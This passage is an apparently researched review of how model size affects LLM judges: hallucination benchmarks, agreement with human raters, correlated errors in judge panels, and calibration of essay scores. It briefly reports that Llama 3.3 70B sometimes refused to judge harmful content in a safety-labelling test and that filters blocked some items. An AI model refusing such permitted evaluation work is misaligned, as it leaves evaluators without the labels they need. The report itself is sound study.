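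The models did additions, solved anagrams, answered questions about cities and science, and reworked text, for example by extracting the domain from an email address. Zhou and colleagues picked a measure of difficulty for each task, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They used a survey to convert these measures to a common scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people whom the respondents would expect to fail. They put each question to the models in 15 wordings and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals and replies that didn't answer the question.

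Larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers and were steadier across wordings, but they still made errors on easy items. No LLaMA model got 60% right even at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty. Tuned models avoided far fewer questions than base models and gave many more wrong answers instead. "Less reliable" in the paper's title refers to how well people can foresee and catch a model's errors, which can get worse even as the share of correct answers rises.

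The study's results for particular models are now out of date. It left out models that use tools or long reasoning, as most leading models now do. Its scaling analysis used training compute, which depends on both parameter count and the amount of training data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count.

A judge with only two permitted verdicts can't avoid the question, so the shift from avoidance to error has no obvious equivalent there. The result on easy items seems more relevant, because a judge with high average agreement may still get some obvious cases wrong. Zhou and colleagues also asked people to mark the models' answers. People often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they considered easy, which is a reason to be careful with human reference verdicts. The exceptions were easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

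### Names of things that don't exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, measured how often newer models confidently answer questions about made-up names. They recombined parts of real names into more than 62,000 new technical terms and entities, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether the thing exists, what it means, when it dates from and where it happened, and counted any reply that didn't abstain as a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies, and on a sample of 120 it agreed with human annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another.

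The table shows hallucination rates, in percent, for two of the four questions. The last column is the average over all four questions and both kinds of name.

| Model | Exists? (terms) | Exists? (entities) | Where? (terms) | Where? (entities) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 16.8 | 13.6 | 9.2 | 33.3 | 21.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4.1 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 24.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 18.6 | 8.9 |
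| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 16.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8 | 8.0 | 14.1 | 43.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9 | 8.0 | 21.5 | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Qwen 3 improves up to 14 billion parameters, then gets much worse at 32 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model invents facts more often than the 8-billion-parameter one on every question except whether a term exists. But the two Llama models come from different releases, so their instruction tuning may differ as well as their size.

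A low rate can reflect a general tendency to abstain rather than good judgement. Jung and Gonen also asked eight models about real, common things, and the best abstainers, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, abstained relatively often on those questions too. They didn't run this check on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models or the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so it is unclear how much of the reversal comes from a greater willingness to answer anything.

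Most of this evidence is about writing an answer, so it bears only indirectly on assessment. The question "Does it exist?" is the closest to an assessment task because it calls for a yes or a no, and the reversal is much weaker there. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model does about as well as the 14-billion one on terms and worse on entities, but it beats the 1.7-billion one on both. The largest reversals occur when the question assumes the thing exists. A judge might be misled in a similar way if its prompt assumes something false about the item.

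### Errors that build up within an answer

In a long answer, each sentence depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can lead to more. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) argues that this effect grows with model size. In the study, 11 models from three families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, wrote long factual answers. A Claude model then split each answer into claims and checked them, using web search in two of the three benchmarks. Chakrabarti used these labels to estimate the error rate at the start of an answer and its relative rise by the end. The table below shows the results for the Qwen3 models on one benchmark, LongFact++. The last column is an approximate calculation from the two before it.

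| Parameters (billions) | Error rate at start | Relative rise | Error rate at end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| 1.7 | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| 8 | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| 14 | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
| 32 | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

The relative rise in error rate from first to last claims grows with model size, though unevenly. But the larger models start with so much lower error rates that they also finish lower, and the 32-billion-parameter model's last claims are far more accurate than the smallest model's first ones. In percentage points, the increase is largest at 4 billion parameters (about 23) and smaller at 32 billion (about 17). "Reliability scales inversely" is therefore true of the relative rise, which is measured against a starting error rate that shrinks with size, but it would mislead readers about which model makes fewer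 mistakes.

There is better evidence that errors lead to further errors. In answers that mixed true and false claims, a false claim made the next one 1.08 times as likely to be false for the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 times as likely for the 8-billion-parameter model. Chakrabarti used a larger model from the same family to steer the smaller one away from its riskiest word choices after a first error, which cut later false claims by 35% to 74%.

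The study covers only the writing of factual text. Such errors can't accumulate when a judge outputs a single letter, but they might when it first reasons for several paragraphs, which Chakrabarti didn't test.

### A ceiling set by the task

Scaling can also stop helping because the task itself doesn't determine the answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

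R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

where X is the input and Y the correct output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes.

Suppose one teacher marks each of 100 essays pass or fail. Forty are clear passes, forty are clear fails, and twenty are so borderline that teachers would split evenly on them. Before anyone reads an essay, a pass and a fail are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. Reading the essays settles 80 verdicts and leaves 20 at even odds, so an average of 0.2 bits remains and R* is 0.8. The best possible judge would match the teacher on about 90 essays, so R* is not an accuracy.

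Majumdar proves that no model of any size can exceed R*. The proof starts from the fact that a model receives only the input, and processing the input can lose information about the correct output but can't add any. The bound also applies to anything computed from the model's output, including a classification label, so it covers models that judge as well as models that write.

Judges fall short of a perfect score for two reasons. Sometimes the prompt leaves out information that exists, as SimpleQA's original rule on numbers did until Haas and colleagues stated the acceptable range. The rest of the shortfall is subjective, and no prompt can remove it. Majumdar also shows that when the ceiling is below 1, scoring models against one reference per item gives somewhat different results with each new set of references, so a ranking of judges can change even though the judges haven't.

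Majumdar derives a scaling law from the same framework. The loss is a term set by whichever is scarcer, parameters or data, plus a floor for the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. The Chinchilla formula is a special case in which parameters and data are in balance. The derivation assumes that the statistical structure of the training tasks follows power laws, which is plausible but not certain.

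As evidence for different ceilings, Majumdar points out that the top scores on most writing benchmarks bunch together well below the maximum, while the mathematics benchmarks with bunched scores are almost solved. This is only suggestive, since the best models may score alike because developers train them in similar ways.

The theory doesn't specify how high the ceiling is for a particular grading task, so someone would have to estimate it from repeated human verdicts. It also predicts a plateau rather than a decline, so it can't explain why Qwen2.5 base got worse at 72 billion parameters or Qwen 3 at 32 billion. Extra parameters can help only a judge that is still below the ceiling, as with the human ceiling on agreement.

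## Judging chatbot answers: results across many model sizes

Four size sweeps have tested how well general models judge text from chatbots and people. Apart from a few specialised models in one sweep, every judge received the task only through its prompt. In all four, the smallest models judged badly on at least some tests, and some mid-sized ones matched models many times larger. The sweeps led to different conclusions about how many parameters a judge needs and why the small ones fail.

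### Scoring answers against a reference

The largest of the four is Judge's Verdict, by Han and colleagues, with 54 judges and 1,994 answers. The questions came from six datasets on subjects such as reading comprehension, technical support and company documents. The answers came from Llama 3.1 with 8 and with 70 billion parameters, a version of the 70-billion model that Nvidia had trained further, and Mixtral 8x22B. The models answered sometimes with supporting documents and sometimes without, which produced a mix of good and bad answers. Three annotators scored each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the kappa between two annotators averaged 0.801.

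Google's Gemma-3-27B reached a kappa of 0.812 with the annotators. Llama-3.1-405B, with fifteen times the parameters, reached 0.790. Han and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so it is safer to treat a gap of 0.022 as a tie. Grouping their 43 open judges by total parameters shows that this tie is typical:

| Total parameters (billions) | Judges | Lowest kappa | Median kappa | Highest kappa |
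| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 8 | 14 | 0.005 | 0.690 | 0.749 |
| 12 to 24 | 6 | 0.634 | 0.704 | 0.774 |
| 27 to 49 | 9 | 0.753 | 0.775 | 0.812 |
| 52 to 405 | 14 | 0.500 | 0.777 | 0.813 |

On this task, the typical judge improved greatly with size up to about 30 billion parameters but not beyond, performing equally well in the two largest size groups. The weakest judge, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, agreed with the annotators no better than chance. The two weakest judges in the top group, Jamba Mini (0.500) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.712), are mixture-of-experts models with 52 and 400 billion parameters in total but only 12 and 17 billion active.

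The same pattern appears within model families. Gemma 3 improves from 0.560 at 1 billion parameters to 0.686 at 12 billion and 0.812 at 27 billion. Across Llama 3.1 and 3.2, scores rise from 0.626 at 3 billion to 0.730 at 8 billion and 0.798 at 70 billion, then level off.

Han and colleagues count a judge as human-level if its scores correlate at 0.80 or more with the annotators' average and its kappa is at most one standard deviation below the kappas between humans. Half of the 54 judges qualified, and the smallest open one among them has 12 billion parameters. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators, so the exact cut-off is fragile. To support their claim about size, Han and colleagues note that their top human-like models, meaning those closest to the average human, have between 30 and 72 billion parameters. But a range that starts at 30 billion is weak evidence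 that size is unimportant.

Han and colleagues attribute good judging to "specific training strategies", but they don't test this, which would require comparing models of the same size whose training differed in known ways. Their results happen to include a few such comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.798, and Nvidia's further-trained version of it scored 0.756. That gap of 0.042 is large given that most of the bigger judges scored between 0.753 and 0.813. Training after pretraining evidently matters, but the comparison doesn't show which part of it does.

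They also did not check whether judges are more or less accurate on answers from their own model family. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa and had also written some of the answers. It might have read familiar phrasing more accurately, which would raise its kappa, or been lenient towards its own work, which would lower it. Writing some of the answers gave no obvious advantage, since Gemma-3-27B did just as well without having written any and Nvidia's Llama did worse despite having written some. Checking for an effect would require breaking down the scores by which model wrote each answer.

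### Four sizes of one model

Yang and colleagues compared sizes within one model family, running Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets. LLMBar has pairs of answers in which the worse one is deliberately appealing. PandaLM has pairs from a broad range of subjects, and the third dataset is a sample from Chatbot Arena. The fourth is a 200-item slice of Judge's Verdict, where the judge had to match a three-level score. The table gives accuracy, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column is the best result from any judge in the study, including larger models from other developers.

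| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMBar | 419 | 0.463 (0.416–0.511) | 0.678 (0.632–0.721) | 0.900 |
| PandaLM | 894 | 0.779 (0.751–0.805) | 0.769 (0.740–0.795) | 0.857 |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 0.625 (0.604–0.646) | 0.688 (0.667–0.708) | 0.742 |
| Judge's Verdict slice | 200 | 0.595 (0.526–0.661) | 0.530 (0.461–0.598) | 0.680 |

The gain on Chatbot Arena was modest compared with the gain on LLMBar. The smallest judge scored highest on the Judge's Verdict slice, but 200 items are too few to establish that it is better.

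Most of the gain on LLMBar came between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, where accuracy rose from 0.463 to 0.617. Yang and colleagues tested each step between neighbouring sizes on the three pairwise datasets, and did the same for successive releases of another developer's model, MiniMax M2, making 18 tests in total. After they tightened the significance threshold to account for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters remained significant, on both LLMBar and Chatbot Arena.

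This is good evidence that 1.7 billion parameters are too few for some judging tasks, but weaker evidence that size stops mattering at 4 billion. Accuracy on LLMBar still rose by 6 points from the 4-billion judge to the 32-billion one, and that rise is harder to detect when tested in two separate steps than in a direct comparison of the two judges.

The Qwen3 models didn't improve with size on PandaLM, although there was room to. Yang and colleagues estimated a human kappa of 0.920 there, and their best judge reached 0.753, so the labels weren't too noisy for a judge to do better. GLM-5.1, a mixture-of-experts model with roughly 750 billion parameters in total, scored highest on LLMBar. Its 0.900 is so far above 0.678 that the Qwen3 models' slow progress after 4 billion parameters can't reflect a limit of the task. GLM-5.1 is also newer and was trained differently, so the gap doesn't isolate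 the effect of size.

Larger judges were less easily swayed by irrelevant features. When Yang and colleagues added harmless filler to answers, the resulting bias in verdicts was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Across eight judges, those with higher accuracy on LLMBar tended to change a smaller share of their verdicts when the two options swapped places (correlation −0.957). Even so, the latest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap.

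### Failing on format

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* measured unreadable verdicts separately from wrong ones. The study started with 37 conversational models as judges, 18 of which had 8 billion parameters or fewer. They had to label 534 items from eight datasets. Six datasets concerned unwanted output, such as harmful advice, personal information or successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), and two concerned correctness.

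The first round tested only format. Each model received 15 items and had to include a valid block of JSON, a standard format for structured data, in at least 90% of its replies. Seven models, all with 3 billion parameters or fewer, failed and were excluded. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial model of unpublished size, also produced faulty JSON, but the study loosened its parser to keep such a prominent model.

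The second round tested correctness on about 30 items per dataset, with an F1 score averaged over five prompts. Models of up to 9 billion parameters needed only 0.85, to give them credit for their lower cost, while larger and commercial models had to exceed 0.90. Even with this lower threshold, Qwen2.5 7B was the only one of the eleven remaining models with 8 billion parameters or fewer to pass. The final twelve also included open models of 9, 12, 14, 24, 32 and 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o, whose size is unpublished, had the best F1 in the full test, 0.96.

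The list of models that passed isn't a ranking by accuracy. Gemma 2 9B passed and Gemma 2 27B didn't, but the larger model had to meet the higher standard. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, missed the list because it was slow, and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini missed it because content filters blocked some of the items. One person labelled everything, so there is no measure of agreement between labellers, and some datasets were tiny (there were 34 jailbreak items).

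Format problems also reappeared among the remaining models. With the longest prompt, which included worked examples, most models of up to 32 billion parameters gave readable output on only 74% to 85% of the jailbreak items. The commercial models did not have this problem. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful content, a format failure unrelated to small size.

The study also tried five specialised models, and all of them did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B. Size didn't make up for this, as ShieldGemma, a safety filter from Google, performed close to chance at both 9 and 27 billion parameters.

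If formatting errors fully explain the disadvantage of small models, it should disappear when software forces every reply into a valid form. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six families, ranging from 7 to 141 billion total parameters, and allowed them to output only a valid score or label. The models judged replies that people had written to hateful messages, and the reference was expert scores for qualities such as relevance and coherence.

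The larger model still had the advantage when the judge chose the better of two replies. It had the higher kappa in 46 of 72 comparisons when both replies answered the same message, and in 59 of 72 when they answered different ones. When the judge scored one reply at a time, the larger model was ahead in 32 cases and behind in 20, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.064). The 72 comparisons come from only six pairs of models, each tested with three prompts on four qualities, so they are far from independent.

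All twelve judges performed poorly, with a highest kappa of 0.25 for choosing between two replies and 0.19 for giving a single score. Four of them, including Command R+ with 104 billion parameters, gave every reply the lowest score in 47 of the 48 single-score set-ups. Forcing a valid format removes one cause of failure, but even a large judge can still give every reply the same score.

### Debate speeches

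Long texts should be harder to judge than short answers. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) had 23 models judge 631 opening debate speeches, averaging about 600 words. Human experts delivered 152 of the speeches, and older automatic systems produced the rest. Fifteen annotators rated each one from 1 to 5 on how good an opening speech it was, so this study has the best human reference of the four.

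Sternlicht and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. They replaced one member of each pair of annotators with the model and computed a weighted kappa on the speeches the pair had in common. They also used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to compare the model's ranking of all the speeches with the ranking by average human score.

Both measures jumped at about 7 billion parameters. Smaller models consistently did badly, and larger ones were generally better. On kappa, Qwen2.5 72B agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another. But Qwen2.5 7B and 14B also beat GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 8B beat Llama 3.1 70B.

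These upsets depend largely on how generously each model scores. Stronger models tended to give lower scores than people did, especially to machine-made speeches. Qwen2.5 72B gave speeches from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 1.5 on average, almost two points below the human ratings. Strictness lowers kappa but not Kendall's tau, and Llama 3.1 70B had a higher tau than the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen2.5 7B was in the weaker group, with a tau below 0.5. So small models beat GPT-4o at matching human scores when raw model scores are used, but this may not hold after post-hoc calibration.

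Two details of the set-up make the effect of size harder to judge. Sternlicht and colleagues ran the Llama and Qwen models above 8 billion parameters in a compressed form that stores each parameter in 4 bits. This can reduce accuracy, which would make the larger models look slightly worse than they are. They also recorded unreadable replies as a score of −1. These came mostly from small models, so reply format may again explain part of their lower results. Asking for a short justification before the score slightly improved the results of most larger models but worsened those of some smaller ones, possibly because their replies became harder to parse.

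### A floor and a plateau

The four studies suggest that judges below a certain size fail outright or do much worse, and that above it there is a wide range of sizes over which parameter count has little relation to agreement. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks this with newer models, testing 21 judges with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion total parameters on 11,765 pairs of responses from 17 public sources. The five judges with fewer than 10 billion parameters agreed with the reference label 59.3% of the time on average. The eight judges with 24 to 32 billion averaged 68.8%, and the seven with more than 100 billion averaged 68.9%. Kimi K3, the largest model, was the best judge at 72.7%, but Gemma 4 31B reached 71.6% with about a ninetieth of the parameters.

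The Qwen3.5 family contributed seven of the judges:

| Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 47.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 59.3% |
| 4 | 4 | 63.8% |
| 9 | 9 | 66.7% |
| 27 | 27 | 70.8% |
| 122 | 10 | 69.0% |
| 397 | 17 | 69.1% |

Accuracy peaks at 27 billion total parameters and then drops slightly, but it rises at every step when the models are ordered by active parameters. Part of the plateau may therefore come from counting the inactive parameters of the two mixture-of-experts models. The pattern doesn't hold between model families, since Gemma 4 26B has 4 billion active parameters but scored 69.2%, beating the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

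The peak at 27 billion parameters also needs some caution, because Cao and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B itself to screen the pairs, based on whether its judgements stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. This screening may have left items that suited that model.

Cao and colleagues also asked the judges which of two responses had more of some quality, such as clarity. The two smallest Qwen3.5 models showed position bias, choosing the second response about 80% of the time regardless of which response came second.

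The number of parameters a reliable judge needs varies by model. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had models judge answers to trivia questions, an easy task on which people agreed almost perfectly. Only the largest judges came close to human agreement. On a chance-corrected scale where people scored 96, Llama 3 70B scored 88 and Llama 3 8B scored 59. Newer small models are better. In Han and colleagues' test, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters had a kappa of 0.749, against 0.532 for the older Qwen2.5 with 7 billion.

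The minimum size for a reliable judge also depends on the test. Qwen2.5 7B had the third-lowest kappa of the 54 judges in Judge's Verdict, but it was the only model of its size to pass the test of 37 judges, and it beat GPT-4o at judging debate speeches.

A small judge can be good enough to find the best chatbot even if it is unreliable on individual answers. Thakur and colleagues had nine models answer the questions, and Mistral 7B ranked the nine almost exactly as people did (a rank correlation of 0.98), although its agreement with them on individual answers was only 66 on the same scale. Simply searching each answer for the reference answer ranked the models equally well.

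### Panels of judges

If single judges stop improving with size, a majority vote among several could still be more accurate. If five judges are each right 67.8% of the time, as Qwen3 32B is on LLMBar, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 81% of the time.

The errors aren't independent. Yang and colleagues asked the same judge repeatedly, with enough randomness for its verdicts to vary, and found that the errors of the Qwen3 models had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972 on LLMBar. The smallest judge's accuracy was 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k correlated ones are worth:

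effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With r at 0.95, five votes are worth 1.04.

Different models make less similar mistakes, but combining them helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 annotators for each pair. The average error correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time. Qwen3-32B outperformed models with hundreds of billions of parameters, such as Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. On two further datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and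 2.5 points, but choosing that judge in advance would require labelled data.

It is less clear whether mixing model families helps. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, barely more than the 0.39 for models from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled products for online shops, found a wider gap, with 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. Sternlicht and colleagues found that combining three weak judges of debate speeches improved results slightly, while combining the strong ones did not.

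Correlated errors also make unanimous verdicts less reliable than they seem. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Almost none would have been wrong if the judges' errors had been independent.

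## Essay scoring: model size and the use of the score scale

Models that score essays share errors too, but their errors are easier to diagnose than those of a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts. A model may rank essays wrongly, or it may rank them well but use the scale differently from a teacher. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies, with QWK ranging from 0.00 to 0.97. Differences in essays, rubrics and prompts could easily hide an effect of model size, so the most useful studies have many models score the same essays under the same instructions.

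### Eighteen open models and one rubric

*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) uses 1,000 essays drawn at random from ASAP 2.0, a public collection of essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. The students read source texts on subjects such as driverless cars and the Electoral College, then argued a position. Each essay has one overall human score from 1 to 6. About 85% of the sample scored 2, 3 or 4, and only 72 essays scored 5 or 6.

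Eighteen models with downloadable weights, from 21 billion to 1.6 trillion total parameters, scored the essays zero-shot. The prompt contained the official rubric, the essay, and an instruction to give a whole-number score from 1 to 6 with a one-sentence reason.

The models' QWK ranged from 0.268 to 0.604, with a median of 0.481. None reached 0.70, a common threshold for using automatic scores in real tests, or the 0.745 that two human raters reach with each other on this collection. The table shows 11 of the 18:

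| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | QWK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 3.6 | 0.268 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 5.1 | 0.317 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 30 | 3 | 0.281 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 120 | unknown | 0.441 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 550 | unknown | 0.490 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 0.467 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 0.472 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 321 | 18 | 0.540 |
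| GLM-5.3 | 753 | 40 | 0.499 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 | 40 | 0.604 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 31 | 0.578 |

Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between total parameters and QWK was 0.37 (p = 0.14), which could be chance. GLM-5.2 scored highest, and Gemma 4 31B came second with a twenty-fourth as many parameters. The 95% interval for the gap between them is −0.007 to 0.061, so the difference is not statistically significant, although GLM-5.2 may be slightly better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did no better than its sibling, which has less than a fifth as many parameters.

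Size did help at the low end. The three weakest models have only 3 to 5 billion active parameters, and they account for most of the stronger correlation between active parameters and QWK (0.58 among the 13 models with a known active count). Format failures also occurred at large sizes. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, returned a readable score for only 22% of the essays.

In an earlier comparison within one model family, the smallest model also did worst and gains levelled off at larger sizes. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had three Llama 3.1 models score all 24,728 essays in ASAP 2.0. With the full rubric in the prompt, QWK was 0.463 at 8 billion parameters, 0.601 at 70 billion and 0.592 at 405 billion. The 70-billion model also beat the 405-billion one on two other essay collections. When the prompt gave the scale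 but no rubric, the 70-billion model's QWK fell to 0.533, a drop about half as large as the gain from 8 to 70 billion parameters.

The two studies can be compared with some confidence, because both tested the gpt-oss models and got similar results (0.317 and 0.299 for the larger model, 0.268 and 0.261 for the smaller). The 70-billion-parameter Llama, released in 2024, therefore did about as well as the best of the 18 newer models, some of which have more than ten times as many parameters.

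### Crowded scores and long essays

All 18 models used too little of the scale, an error called score compression. Of their scores, 97% were 2, 3 or 4. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that human raters scored 6, and 2.15 to those the raters scored 1. Of the essays that the raters scored 5 or 6, the typical model gave only 3% the same score.

Average error can hide a model's tendency to score weak essays too high and strong essays too low. Kimi-K2.6 made both errors, but they largely cancelled out, so its scores were only 0.01 points too low on average.

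The models' scores also depended too little on essay length. Their median rank correlation with word count was 0.42, compared with 0.73 for human scores. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of the essays (up to 234 words) 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth (478 words or more) 0.78 points too low. Agreement with the raters also differed by topic, with a median QWK of 0.38 on driverless cars and 0.58 on car-free cities. It was generally highest on topics where the human scores depended least on length.

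Chatbot judges often have the opposite fault and favour longer answers. In essay scoring, it is unclear whether the model or the raters are at fault. Longer essays may score higher because they develop an argument more fully, or because raters reward length itself. In the second case, a model that ignores length may follow the rubric better than the raters do, but its QWK would still be lower.

### Calibrating the scores step by step

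Post-hoc calibration can do more than add a constant to every score. Rangel and Davalos's most successful version starts from a small set of human-scored essays and works like this:

1. Use the human-scored essays to find the three models with the highest QWK, and average their scores for each essay. In the paper's example, all three models gave a 610-word essay a 3, so the average is 3.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the human score from this average and the essay's length. One run with 100 human-scored essays produced s = −6.91 + 0.57 × average score + 1.39 × ln(words). For the example, s is about 3.7.
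3. Choose five cut-points that divide s into six bands, one for each score. They start where each band holds the same share of essays as the human raters gave that score, and then move one at a time to raise QWK. In this run they ended at 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03.
4. Count the cut-points below s. The example's 3.7 is above three of them, so the essay gets a 4. That is closer than the models' 3, but still a point below the 5 that the human raters gave it.

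In this formula, doubling the number of words adds 0.96 to s, while one more point from each of the three models adds only 0.57. If all three models gave a 3 to a 200-word essay, its final score would be 2, but a 300-word essay with the same ratings would get a 3.

Rangel and Davalos tried several versions, each on 40 random splits of the essays, and tested them on the essays left over. The table gives the average QWK for three sizes of calibration set:

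| Method | 25 essays | 100 essays | 400 essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best model, no calibration | 0.540 | 0.575 | 0.590 |
| Best model with cut-points | 0.496 | 0.538 | 0.601 |
| Average of best three, with cut-points | 0.573 | 0.621 | 0.643 |
| Essay length alone, with cut-points | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
| Average of best three plus length, with cut-points | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.771 |

The first row varies because the human-scored essays determine which model counts as best, and a small set sometimes picks the wrong one.

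With 100 human-scored essays, the last method gave a 5 or 6 to 71% of the essays that deserved one, compared with 9% for the best uncalibrated model. It also carried over fairly well to new topics. When Rangel and Davalos fitted it on six topics and tested it on the seventh, QWK averaged 0.74. The main exception was car-free cities, the topic with the longest essays, where calibration lowered QWK from 0.70 to 0.63.

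### Is calibration the limit?

Rangel and Davalos conclude that zero-shot scoring is "limited by calibration, not model capacity", but their own table supports this only in part. Cut-points should repair a single model's scores if it orders the essays well and only misuses the scale. But cut-points set with 100 human-scored essays lowered the model's QWK from 0.575 to 0.538 and tripled the share of essays scored wrong by two points or more, to 19.6%. Even with 400 essays, QWK rose by only about 0.01.

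Rangel and Davalos's explanation is that adjusting the cut-points can do little when a model gives whole-number scores. A model that gives almost every essay a 2, 3 or 4 sorts them into three groups, and no cut-point can split a group. This is plausible, since averaging three models gives finer scores and performs better. Asking one model for a finer score would be a more direct test, but they used only one prompt.

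Most of the gain came from adding length, which raised the average of the best three models from 0.621 to 0.758. Length alone beat every calibration that used only model scores. Adding word count does more than translate a model's scores onto the human scale, because it is new information about the essay. Rangel and Davalos acknowledge that including it partly reproduces the raters' reliance on length, and they advise against using it to score essays when the result has consequences for students.

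Much of the error comes from ranking the essays in the wrong order. The typical model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the human scores, well below the 0.73 for a simple word count. Cut-points can merge neighbouring scores but can't reorder essays. The typical model's scores were also compressed, with 0.62 times the spread of the human scores. By the QWK formula, a judge with that spread and the same average score as the raters has a QWK of about nine-tenths of its Pearson correlation with them. Stretching the scores to the human spread would therefore raise a QWK of 0.48 to only roughly 0.54.

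Kucia and colleagues' best result supports the same conclusion. With the full rubric, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's scores were only 0.05 points too low on average, and their standard deviation was 0.91, close to the raters' 1.01. Its QWK was still only 0.601, and by the same formula, matching the raters' mean and spread exactly would raise it to about 0.605.

There is better evidence for the calibration view in an experiment that avoids the scale altogether. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, asked models which of two essays was better, in both orders, and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. They then trained a small network to turn 5,000 such comparisons into one score per essay, and stretched the results over the rubric's range. On ASAP, an older collection of school essays that came before ASAP 2.0, this changed the average QWK as follows:

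| Judge | Parameters (billions) | Scoring each essay | Comparing pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 0.315 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 0.194 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o | unpublished | 0.509 | 0.653 |

GPT-4o had a large lead when the models scored essays directly, but no lead when they compared pairs of essays. Small models can evidently pick the better of two essays more reliably than they can grade one. However, the network that produced the final scores also used a numerical summary of each essay from a separate OpenAI model. That summary was the same for all three judges, so it may have reduced the differences between them.

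Stretching scores to fill the scale can also reveal an effect of model size that compression had hidden. In *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters score 1,199 of the older ASAP essays. The models rated traits such as organisation from 0 to 10, one at a time, and a program averaged the ratings. The 3-billion model gave mostly 2s, 3s and 4s, and its QWK of 0.204 was below the 1.5-billion model's 0.336. The researchers then stretched each model's averages so that its lowest-rated essay got the bottom score and its highest-rated essay got the top one, which requires no human scores. QWK became 0.195, 0.353 and 0.388 in order of size, although the gap between the two larger models could be chance. Essay length alone, stretched in the same way, reached 0.523, higher than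 any of the models.

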